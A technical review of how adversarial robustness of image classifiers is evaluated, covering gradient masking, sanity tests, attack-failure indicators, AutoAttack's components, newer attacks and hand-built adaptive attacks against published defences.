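| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem at β = 3 with batches of 128, but not at β = 1. Masking was rarer with fewer classes, appearing in only one of 18 CIFAR-10 runs. A TRADES figure from a single seed may therefore be accurate or badly inflated, depending on the settings.

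The inner attack in TRADES searches for a perturbation that greatly changes the network's output, and the training step then shrinks that change. Li and colleagues think the network overfits to this attack until gradient-based searches can no longer find large changes. In some masked epochs, the network classified the perturbed training images more accurately than the clean ones. Some runs recovered without intervention after an unusually large weight update. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding noise to the first ten batches of the epoch after masking appeared. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs.

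### Four sanity tests

The usual tests for masking compare two attacks, one of which ought to be stronger. If it does worse, something is wrong with it.

An iterative attack should find more errors than a single-step one because it can correct its direction along the way. If FGSM finds more errors than PGD, PGD has probably got stuck. But PGD can also beat FGSM on a masked network. It did so by 73 points after catastrophic overfitting, so Gomes treats a very large gap as another warning sign. In that case, only the PGD figure is correct.

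Gradient-based attacks should also beat gradient-free ones, because a white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, and more. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of attack input by input. Suppose a gradient-based attack fools a network on 50 of 100 images and a gradient-free attack fools it on 40. If the gradient-based attack missed 20 of those 40 images, it failed to find adversarial examples that exist, even though its overall success rate is higher.

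This test depends on an effective gradient-free attack. Many such attacks need the network's confidence scores, which a defence can round or hide, and Carlini and colleagues found that these attacks did poorly against randomised models. Hard-label attacks, which use only the predicted class, are harder to block by accident but need many more queries. A transfer attack instead creates adversarial examples on a similar substitute network and tries them on the defence. In the paper that proposed thermometer encoding, transferred examples reduced the defence's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

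A larger ε should never raise accuracy, because it only adds to the attacker's options. A large enough ε should reduce accuracy to chance, because the attacker can then turn every image the same shade of grey. With no limit on ε, the attacker can substitute a picture of another class, so accuracy should reach zero. The network that Gomes trained with FGSM at 16/255 fails the first of these checks, because its accuracy under FGSM rose from 77.0% at 8/255 to 88.5% at 16/255. However, an attack that succeeds at a very large ε can still miss most errors within a small one.

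Random noise should do worse than any real attack, so if it finds errors that the attack missed, the attack is clearly defective. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points per image, and Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000. The evaluator learns little if noise finds no errors, because errors can be too rare for random sampling to hit. With 10,000 points, the chance of finding an error is 63% if the network misclassifies one in 10,000 of the allowed inputs, but only 1% if it misclassifies one in a million.

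One defence nearly passed all the tests Gomes ran. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation are variants of adversarial training, and robust self-training is included for comparison. SPSA is the gradient-free attack.

| Attack | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation | Robust self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 71.5% | 76.0% | 66.5% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 67.5% | 73.5% | 59.0% |
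| SPSA, 8/255 | 67.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 61.5% | 70.0% | 33.0% |
| PGD, no limit | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 57.0% |

For feature scattering, PGD beat FGSM, came within half a point of SPSA, and reduced accuracy to zero when the perturbation size was unlimited. Yet PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 28.5 points. The sizes of the differences in the table were warning signs. SPSA should have done clearly worse than PGD, as it did on robust self-training, and doubling ε should have lowered accuracy by far more than 6 points.

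### Indicators of attack failure

Sanity tests can show that an attack failed, but not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) presents six indicators that automatically diagnose the cause, each linked to a fix.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | EOT |
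| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial input but ends on a harmless one | Return the best point of the run |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The input fools a simplified stand-in for the defence, but not the defence itself | Attack the complete defence |
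| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Another loss |

The evaluator checks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on a few images before running the full attack, since either problem would make the full run a waste of computation. Silent success is a programming error in which the attack finds an adversarial example but doesn't return it. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries, all of which returned the last point rather than the best.

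They tested the indicators on defences whose original evaluations were mostly known to be wrong, using 100 images for each:

| Defence | Indicators triggered | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
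| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

Raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 was enough to fix the attack on ensemble diversity. The attack on k-winners-take-all, a defence by Xiao and colleagues, needed gradients averaged over 2,000 noisy points. Even then, two indicators appeared on some images, so the accuracy estimate of 9% may be too high. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, 100-step PGD triggered no indicator and left 48% accuracy.

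The indicators can also raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues applied Auto-PGD to six published robust networks, and the attack failed on at least two of ten images on each network even without a perturbation limit. They called all six evaluations unreliable. But Gomes's unlimited PGD reduced the accuracy of one of the six, robust self-training, to zero. The alarm may therefore reflect how Auto-PGD behaves without a limit rather than masking at 8/255. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator triggers.

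### Does a flat curve rule out masking?

A defence's gradients can be flawed even if accuracy levels off as the attack is given more steps and restarts. Designers of defences often report this levelling off as proof that their gradients are sound, but it shows only that more of the same attack would find little. If every run follows the same flawed loss or gradient, they will all miss the same errors.

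Defensive distillation is an extreme case of gradient masking. Accuracy stayed at 99% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, because underflow had reduced the gradient to zero, but it fell to zero when the same attack used the DLR loss. More steps cannot help an attack that has no gradient to follow, and neither can a new random start if the gradient is zero there too.

Changing the loss does not always reveal gradient masking either. In the masked TRADES run, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with DLR and FAB gave robust accuracies between 18.85% and 19.24%, all at least 8 points too high. These three attacks have different objectives, but they all use the network's gradients. Square Attack was the only attack in the run that did not.

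One earlier warning sign in that run was that replacing 10-step PGD with Auto-PGD on the same loss lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, compared with 0.5 points on the regular run. Flat curves are still worth reporting because they rule out an attack that was too short. To count as evidence against masking, they need support from attacks that get their information another way.

### What the path of an attack shows

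An evaluator can also record what happens at each step of an attack. One measure is the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, which Li and colleagues used to detect masking during training. It is the largest further rise in the loss that the current gradient promises within the allowed set. Under an L∞ budget, for a clean image x and an attack that has reached xₖ,

FOSC = ε · ‖∇L(xₖ)‖₁ − (xₖ − x) · ∇L(xₖ)

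where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient is (3, −1), and the attack has raised both pixels by ε. Then FOSC is 4ε − 2ε = 2ε. The second pixel is at the wrong edge, and moving it to the other edge should raise the loss by 2ε.

In a TRADES run with gradient masking, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 and the gradients at different attack steps became less aligned, but accuracy under PGD hardly changed. Comparing a network's FOSC with its value earlier in training is therefore a useful way to detect masking. A low FOSC doesn't rule masking out, however, because FOSC is also zero when the gradient has vanished.

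Comparisons between networks are harder to interpret. Gomes measured the cosine similarity between the perturbations found by FGSM and by PGD. The similarity was between 0.65 and 0.77 for nine published defences without obvious masking, 0.48 for feature scattering, 0.45 for adversarial interpolation and 0.07 after catastrophic overfitting. But it was also low, between 0.06 and 0.29, for undefended networks on which PGD succeeded every time. A low value shows that the loss surface is strongly curved, but not whether PGD will succeed.

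Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked in August whether such measurements can reveal how robust a network is. The study was small, using one compact network design and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing. Durgule trained one network with ε = 0.1 and another with ε = 0.2. When attacked at ε = 0.2, the first kept 8.35% accuracy and the second 68.24%. Yet their average losses rose similarly during a 20-step attack and ended only 0.052 apart. Durgule concluded that loss curves and gradient alignment do not reliably separate weak networks from strong ones, but that the number of steps before each image's first misclassification does.

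The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Durgule recorded the published curves at ε = 0.1, where the two networks had nearly equal robust accuracy (72.98% and 75.26%), so similar losses are unsurprising. Gradient alignment at the first step was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 but 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The less aligned network was more robust at the larger budget, which supports the warning against inferring robustness from alignment. The count of steps to failure also includes images that survive the whole attack, so it partly measures robust accuracy again.

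### Tests with a known answer

All these diagnostics share a difficulty: the evaluator doesn't know how many errors the attack should have found. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, avoid it by building a network that has an adversarial example for every image tested. Their binarisation test works as follows for each image x:

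1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Draw random points well inside the allowed set, and one or more points on its boundary.
3. Train a new final layer with two classes. It must put x and the inner points in one class and the boundary points in the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new network, starting from x.

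The boundary points are adversarial examples by construction, so an attack that finds none has failed. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits span the same range as the original ones, which preserves any problem caused by the size of the logits. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images.

The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences with flawed evaluations failed the test. One defence, by Sarkar and colleagues, had a published robust accuracy of 60.15%, and nobody had broken it. The original attack on it found the planted errors on only 4% of images. The code had left some of the network's internal statistics free to change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 100% and reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

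Defences that reject suspicious inputs need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted examples escape the detector. In the inverted version, the attack must find planted examples that the detector catches. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version, but it should not pass both. For a detector by Yang and colleagues, the original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. An attack designed for both parts of the defence scored 99% and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

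The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack pushed images away from the predicted class instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this flaw because its network makes no mistakes on clean images. The other evaluation was of feature scattering, the defence that had nearly passed the sanity tests. Random sampling alone found the planted errors on more than 75% of images, so the test was too easy to expose a weak attack.

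The test's difficulty therefore has to be tuned, by adding inner points to make it harder or boundary points to make it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes only if it then clearly beats random sampling with the same number of queries. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, since the planted errors may be easier to find than the real ones. If an attack fails the test, any errors it has already found still count. Four of the improved attacks broke the defences they targeted but still scored below 95%, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

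In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) add test cases called canaries to the training data. Each canary is an image close to a decision boundary, deliberately mislabeled as its closest rival class. After training, they keep the canaries whose wrong labels the network learned, and use 20-step PGD to push each prediction back to the true class.

On CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, 1% of the training images were canaries. The network learned the wrong label for 67.40% of them, and the attack restored the true class for 91.10% of those. An ordinary attack at the same budget of 8/255 succeeded on only 36.82% of correctly classified images. With TRADES, the attack restored the true class for 64.29% of the learned canaries, although the ordinary attack succeeded at a similar rate, 38.65%.

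Jung and Szyller present the method as a way to find a defence's weakest points, and the high recovery rates are partly due to their choice of images near the boundary. The method is not a strict test of the attack, because the true class may not be reachable within the budget, in which case recovery fails however strong the attack is. The recovery attack also relies on gradients, so masking could hide weak canaries as it hides ordinary errors.

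## How much does the choice of attack change the result?

Replacing a single cross-entropy attack with a stronger set of attacks lowers robust accuracy by a few percentage points on most adversarially trained networks, but can lower it by 30 points or more on networks with misleading gradients. The broadest evidence comes from Croce and Hein, who ran AutoAttack with the same settings on dozens of published networks.

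### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Ordinary PGD requires a choice of step size, and no single choice suits every network. The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks after five runs of 100 PGD steps with cross-entropy loss and ε = 8/255. The first network, by Rice, Wong and Kolter, was trained with ordinary adversarial training.

| Network | PGD, step ε/10 | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | Auto-PGD |
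|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | 56.87% | 56.82% | 57.55% | 56.76% |
| Free adversarial training | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |

The largest step is the worst choice for the first two networks, but on feature scattering it beats the other fixed steps by more than nine points.

Auto-PGD starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. The user chooses only the number of steps. Under an L∞ budget, a run works as follows:

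1. Set the step size η to 2ε. This is the full width of the allowed range, so a pixel can cross from one edge to the other in a single step.
2. Take an ordinary PGD step from the current point: z = Proj(xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).
3. Combine it with the previous movement: xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)).
4. At fixed checkpoints, decide whether to halve η.
5. After halving η, return to the point with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

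The third item is the momentum term, which keeps some of the earlier direction. This matters most early in the run, when single steps are very long. Suppose a pixel was 1 level above its original value at the previous step and is 3 levels above it now, and the PGD step would take it to 8 levels above. The new value is 3 + 0.75 · 5 + 0.25 · 2 = 7.25 levels above the original.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. They scale with the length of the run, so a run of 1,000 steps explores with its first step size for 220 steps. At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

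- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, that means 16 or fewer of the 22 steps.
- Auto-PGD did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

The second condition detects attacks that keep moving without making progress. An attack that repeatedly gains a little on three steps and loses it all on the fourth would always pass the 75% test. With a budget of 8 levels, Auto-PGD's first step is 16 levels, and halving it at each of the first seven checkpoints would make the final step an eighth of a level.

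Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. The six versions used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. The best version overall used momentum and a step size of ε/4. Average accuracy was lower under Auto-PGD than under that version, by 0.84 points with cross-entropy, 0.96 with the margin loss and 1.94 with DLR.

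On most of the networks where Auto-PGD lost, a fixed step of 2ε did best, as it did on feature scattering. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences make the loss surface unsuitable for gradient ascent. In that case, PGD with a huge step works as a kind of informed random search, and Auto-PGD loses this advantage when it shortens its steps.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order:

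1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, which is unaffected by the scale of the logits. It makes nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at a different wrong class.
3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, also with nine targeted runs of 100 steps.
4. Square Attack, for one run of 5,000 queries.

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. They include every wrong class on a ten-class dataset, but leave out 990 of the 999 wrong classes on a 1,000-class dataset.

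FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. At each point, it treats the network as linear and estimates the distance to the boundary between the correct class and a rival. For L∞ perturbations, the estimate is the difference between the two logits divided by the sum of the absolute entries of that difference's gradient. If a rival's logit is 3 lower and the gradient sum is 200, the boundary is 0.015 away. If another rival's logit is only 2 lower but the gradient sum is 100, its boundary is 0.02 away, which is farther despite the smaller logit difference.

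FAB moves towards the estimated decision boundary while staying near the original image. After each success, it steps back towards the original to look for a smaller perturbation. AutoAttack counts the image as broken if the smallest perturbation found is within ε. The original version of FAB compares all the other classes at every step, which requires a gradient for every class and takes too much computation with 100 classes or more. The targeted version considers one other class at a time.

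Square Attack uses the network's scores but no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square patch of the image and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The patches start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. Zero or misleading gradients cannot affect this search, but a run of 5,000 queries may be too short. On the k-winners-take-all network of Xiao and colleagues, Croce and Hein's standard run reduced accuracy to 20.44%. Ten runs of 10,000 queries reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

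Each attack runs only on the images that survived the attacks before it. This does not change the final accuracy, because one success is enough to count an image as broken, and it saves a great deal of computation. However, the accuracy after each stage depends on the order of the attacks. If FAB breaks no further images after targeted DLR, it might still have broken nearly all the same images by itself.

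Croce and Hein therefore also ran each attack on every image. The table compares the attacks on 49 networks. For each attack, the last column gives the largest amount by which a network's accuracy under that attack exceeded its accuracy under the best single attack.

| Attack | Networks with accuracy below the published figure | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89.5 points |
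| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 45 | 11.9 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 | 58.8 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 88.5 points |

Targeted DLR is the safest single choice, but even it overestimated the robustness of k-winners-take-all by almost 12 points. Three of the four attacks each failed almost completely on at least one network that another attack broke.

### What the 2020 re-evaluation found

The 49 networks came from recent papers and were deterministic: they always gave the same output for the same input. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and more than 30 points for eight. The median drop was 3.92 points, so a typical published figure was only somewhat too high.

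The attack may not account for all of each drop. Some papers had measured accuracy on only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain three networks. One of these three had the largest drop of all, from 64.25% to zero.

Three CIFAR-10 networks show how the choice of attack affects different defences. Zhang and Xu's network, which uses adversarial interpolation, nearly passed several sanity tests for gradient masking. Qin and colleagues trained theirs to behave almost linearly near each image.

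| Attack | Runs | Rice and colleagues | Zhang and Xu | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.34% | 90.25% | 86.28% |
| Published evaluation | | 58% | 68.7% | 52.81% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 57.00% | 71.40% | 55.70% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 5 | 56.76% | 69.36% | 55.45% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | 5 | 55.72% | 49.40% | 55.46% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 | 53.43% | 37.54% | 52.85% |
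| FAB, targeted | 9 | 53.83% | 38.99% | 53.28% |
| Square Attack | 1 | 61.37% | 66.88% | 60.01% |
| AutoAttack, all four combined | | 53.42% | 36.45% | 52.84% |

The network of Rice and colleagues is a typical case. The cross-entropy attack roughly reproduces the published accuracy, and four more runs lower it by only 0.24 points. The targeted DLR attack lowers it by another 3.33 points. Adding the other three attacks changes the result by 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000. An evaluator who only restarted the cross-entropy attack would have seen the accuracy level off more than three points too high.

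On Zhang and Xu's network, the loss matters far more. One run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gives a higher accuracy than the published 68.7%, so on its own it could seem to confirm that figure. Targeted DLR then lowers accuracy by almost 34 points. Combining the attacks removes another 1.09 points, so other attacks succeed on some images where targeted DLR fails. Square Attack finds more errors than five runs of the cross-entropy attack, so comparing those two would have raised suspicion. A comparison with targeted DLR would not have, because Square Attack finds far fewer errors than targeted DLR does.

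Qin and colleagues reported the only robust accuracy that AutoAttack failed to lower. Their 180 runs of 200 steps took up to 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack's targeted DLR runs used at most 900 steps per image and came within 0.04 percentage points of the same result. Thorough attacks of different designs can therefore agree closely, though one may take 40 times as many steps as the other. The agreement is reassuring but does not prove that 52.8% is the true robust accuracy, because both attacks could have missed the same errors.

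### Are more targets better than more restarts?

An evaluator can repeat an attack from different random starting points or aim each run at a different class. Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of untargeted DLR with nine targeted runs. The targeted runs gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The median difference was about 2.5 points and the largest was 12.48. Targeted FAB also gave lower accuracy than untargeted FAB in 29 of 32 cases, though usually by less than a point.

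The comparison favours the targeted attacks because they had nine runs instead of five. The four extra runs probably explain only a small part of the difference. On Rice and colleagues' network, increasing the number of cross-entropy runs from one to five gained 0.24 points, while switching from five untargeted DLR runs to nine targeted ones gained 2.29. Still, a test with equal numbers of runs would have better isolated the benefit of targeting.

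On MNIST, restarts did better than targeting despite having fewer runs. Untargeted DLR gave lower accuracy than targeted DLR on six of nine networks, by up to 1.41 points, and tied on another. Untargeted FAB gave lower accuracy than targeted FAB on eight of the nine. This fits Gowal and colleagues' finding that robust CIFAR-10 networks are closer to linear than an MNIST network, which makes new starts on the CIFAR-10 networks less likely to reach a different wrong class.

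Croce and Hein nevertheless kept the targeted versions for MNIST, because Square Attack was the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine networks. On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while targeted DLR reduced it to 90.57%. By the usual sanity test, Square Attack's strength is a sign that these networks' gradients may be partly masked.

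### Which parts of AutoAttack do the work?

In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues added AutoAttack's components one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 8/255 and no random initialisation. They tested three adversarially trained networks (a WideResNet-28-10, a smaller PreActResNet-18 and the vision transformer XCiT-L12) and a fourth that used k-winners-take-all, which obfuscates its gradients. The table gives the share of all test images broken after each stage, with the average number of queries per image in brackets.

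| Attacks so far | WideResNet | PreActResNet | XCiT | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 28.6% (196) | 38.8% (186) | 40.3% (195) | 64.3% (142) |
| + targeted DLR | 32.2% (1,440) | 41.4% (1,260) | 41.8% (1,262) | 75.6% (629) |
| + FAB | 32.2% (3,290) | 41.4% (2,859) | 41.9% (2,848) | 75.6% (1,267) |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% (6,683) | 41.4% (5,792) | 41.9% (5,755) | 86.5% (1,818) |

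On the three adversarially trained networks, FAB and Square Attack used almost 80% of the queries and together broke one image that the first two attacks had missed, on the transformer. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, they broke none. An experiment with 1,000 images cannot detect gains much smaller than 0.1 points, but Croce and Hein's results on full test sets suggest that the gains from adding these two attacks are usually small on ordinary networks.

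Starting from a random point instead of the clean image (random initialisation) changed the final success rate by at most 0.1 points on the adversarially trained networks, and did not always raise it. This is consistent with the earlier evidence for restarts, because Melis and colleagues changed where each run began but did not add runs.

Square Attack is worth keeping because of its result on the fourth network, where it cut measured robust accuracy from 24.4% to 13.5%. It used fewer queries there than on the other networks because fewer images had survived the earlier attacks. An image that survives all four attacks takes close to 10,000 queries, so AutoAttack is slowest on the most robust networks.

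Melis and colleagues recommend the first two attacks for standard robust networks and the full set when the evaluator suspects obfuscated gradients. But evaluators do not always know when to suspect them. Li and colleagues found masked TRADES runs that looked normal under 10-step PGD, and only Square Attack revealed how weak one of them was. As a safeguard that takes less compute than the full set, an evaluator could run Square Attack on a random sample of the surviving inputs. If it broke none of 300, the evaluator could be 95% confident that it would break no more than about 1% of the rest.

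Shortening the attacks can also inflate the measured accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran AutoAttack with fewer steps than the standard version and without FAB, and reports accuracies about half a point higher than the full AutoAttack gives for the same networks. Leaving out FAB probably explains little of this difference, given the results of Melis and colleagues. The paper argues that comparisons within its table remain fair because the same attack was used on every network, but this holds only if the shortened attack misses about as many errors on each one.

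### Stronger and cheaper attacks

Attacks published since mid-2024 have lowered AutoAttack's figures, but mostly by small fractions of a point. Their main advantage is speed.

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) measures the margin in probabilities instead of logits. Its loss is the largest wrong-class probability minus the correct class's probability. The gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of two terms, one that moves the input away from the correct class and one that moves it towards the most likely wrong class. The attack optimizes only one of the two probabilities for the first 25 of its 100 steps, then optimizes the full difference.

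On its own, this attack came close to AutoAttack on 29 leading robust networks in about 3% of the time. Combined with targeted DLR, it gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time. The combination is faster largely because it leaves out FAB and Square Attack. When Melis and colleagues stopped AutoAttack after its first two attacks, the running time on the WideResNet fell by a similar amount.

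Xie and colleagues also combined 17 attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 networks in their test. On nine of them, accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points below AutoAttack's figure. On the tenth, which they list as "Mixing", it fell from 68.06% to 67.07%, which moved the network from third place to fifth. AutoAttack's error is therefore small on most leading networks, but it varies enough to change the order when their scores are this close.

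*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack into stages. The first stage lowers the correct class's probability. Each later stage lowers the probability of another high-ranking class, so that more goes to the most likely wrong class. The main comparison with AutoAttack covered eight adversarially trained networks, four for CIFAR-10 and four for CIFAR-100. On average, SDM alone broke 0.25 percentage points fewer images than AutoAttack, using 15–20% of the computation. AutoAttack with SDM in place of Auto-PGD broke 0.41 points more than the original AutoAttack.

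Their experiments also show that adding a second loss can help more than improving the step-size rule, because the second loss breaks different images. On one CIFAR-10 network, 500 steps of PGD broke 56.55% of images, and 500 steps of an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's broke 56.28%. The two attacks did not break all the same images, and together they broke 58.12%. Auto-PGD broke 57.28% in 500 steps, half as many as the pair used in total, and the images it broke included nearly all of those that PGD had broken.

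Both new losses use probabilities, so very large logits can make their gradients vanish, as with cross-entropy. Xie and colleagues' combination still includes targeted DLR, which avoids this problem, but no gradient-free attack. The tests on ordinary robust networks do not show how these methods would perform on a defence like k-winners-take-all.

Other researchers have changed how an attack chooses its targets or combines its losses. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) ranks the target classes by a rule derived from linear classifiers rather than by their logits. In its experiments, Auto-PGD with these targets broke every image that AutoAttack broke and several more, and ran five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet. Better targeting should help most on ImageNet, where nine targets cover less than 1% of the classes.

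*MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) optimises eight losses together. The attack keeps a small set of perturbed images, takes the highest value that any of them reaches on each loss, and tries to raise the lowest of these eight values. One image can therefore raise several compatible losses while another raises those that conflict with them. The method did better than eight separate single-loss attacks, and an analysis of which losses worked well together led to a version that uses only three.

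Scionis and colleagues instead choose how many queries to give each existing attack. They score a set of attacks by comparing its accuracy curve over all perturbation sizes with the lowest curve that their whole pool can produce. A set that matches the pool scores 1. Suppose a network has 90% clean accuracy and the pool's curve reaches zero at ε = 0.1. If accuracy stayed at 90% up to that point, the area under the curve would be 0.09. If the area is 0.038 for the pool and 0.040 for the chosen set, the set scores (0.09 − 0.040) / (0.09 − 0.038), or about 0.96.

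They tested the chosen sets on 13 networks that they had not used for the selection. Under L2 budgets, a set with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack's score on 12 of them, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. Under L∞ budgets, the chosen sets did so on at most 10 of the 13. Even with a free choice of attacks and more queries than AutoAttack, they could not improve on it on every network. The score also measures only how close a set comes to the best result in the pool, so a set can score 1 even if every attack in the pool misses some errors.

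## When is a standard attack suite not enough?

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every network, so it can miss errors when none of them suits the defence. It cannot test some defences at all. For example, if a defence rejects suspicious inputs, an attack has to fool the classifier and get past the detector, and none of the four is designed to do both. Evaluators then need an adaptive attack, which they design for a particular defence after studying how it works.

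Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack had been run on four of the 13 defences they broke, and it only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. On an adversarially trained network with k-winners-take-all, AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a network of the same kind to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. That takes up to two million gradient computations per image, far more than AutoAttack uses, so some of the gain came from extra computation.

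### How to build an adaptive attack

For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and source code and wrote down why the published attacks might have failed. They tested these guesses in small experiments, chose a loss that matched the attacker's goal and a way to optimise it, and repeated the process as they learned more. They kept each attack as close to plain gradient descent as they could, because faults are easier to find in a simple attack. Many of the defences' designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. Twelve of the 13 design teams replied, and all twelve accepted the results.

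One of the defences, ensemble diversity, averages the predictions of several networks. Its training rewards the networks for disagreeing about the wrong classes, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool them all. Its original evaluation included many attacks, but three of them were close variants of PGD that took only ten steps of size ε/10.

Two results looked odd before Tramèr and colleagues ran any attack. At ε = 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4%, higher than a leading adversarially trained network's 27.8%. PGD was also a weaker attack from a random start than from the clean image, probably because ten steps of ε/10 cannot move a pixel from one edge of the allowed range to the other.

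Tramèr and colleagues then strengthened the attack one change at a time, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (published settings) | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

Increasing the number of steps beyond 250 made no difference, so a plot of accuracy against steps would have levelled off at 10%. The attack that broke the remaining images works in the opposite direction from PGD, starting at a misclassified image far from the original and moving along the decision boundary towards the original.

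AutoAttack would probably have exposed this defence too, because Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and takes 100 of them. Attacking another of the 13 defences required a new loss. That defence has one detector per class, which scores how much an input looks like that class. The defence picks the class with the highest score and rejects the input if that score is below a threshold. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks, since its designers had tested it with a simple attack built for it.

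That attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the scores are (5, 3, 1), the first class is correct and the threshold is 4. Raising every score by 4 gives (9, 7, 5), which increases the attack's objective from 3 to 7 but leaves the prediction correct. Changing the scores to (5, 6, 1) causes an error, but the objective reaches only 6. Even a perfect search could therefore select a harmless input over an adversarial one, and extra steps or restarts would not help.

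Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn. Their attack raised the target class's score relative to the highest other score until the target class led, then raised it further to avoid rejection. With a threshold that rejects 5% of clean inputs, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

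### Can adaptation be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand, and that no automated tool can evaluate every defence comprehensively. Their informal theorem supports this for any fixed attack, but it may not cover a language-model agent, which can read a defence's code and write a new attack against it.

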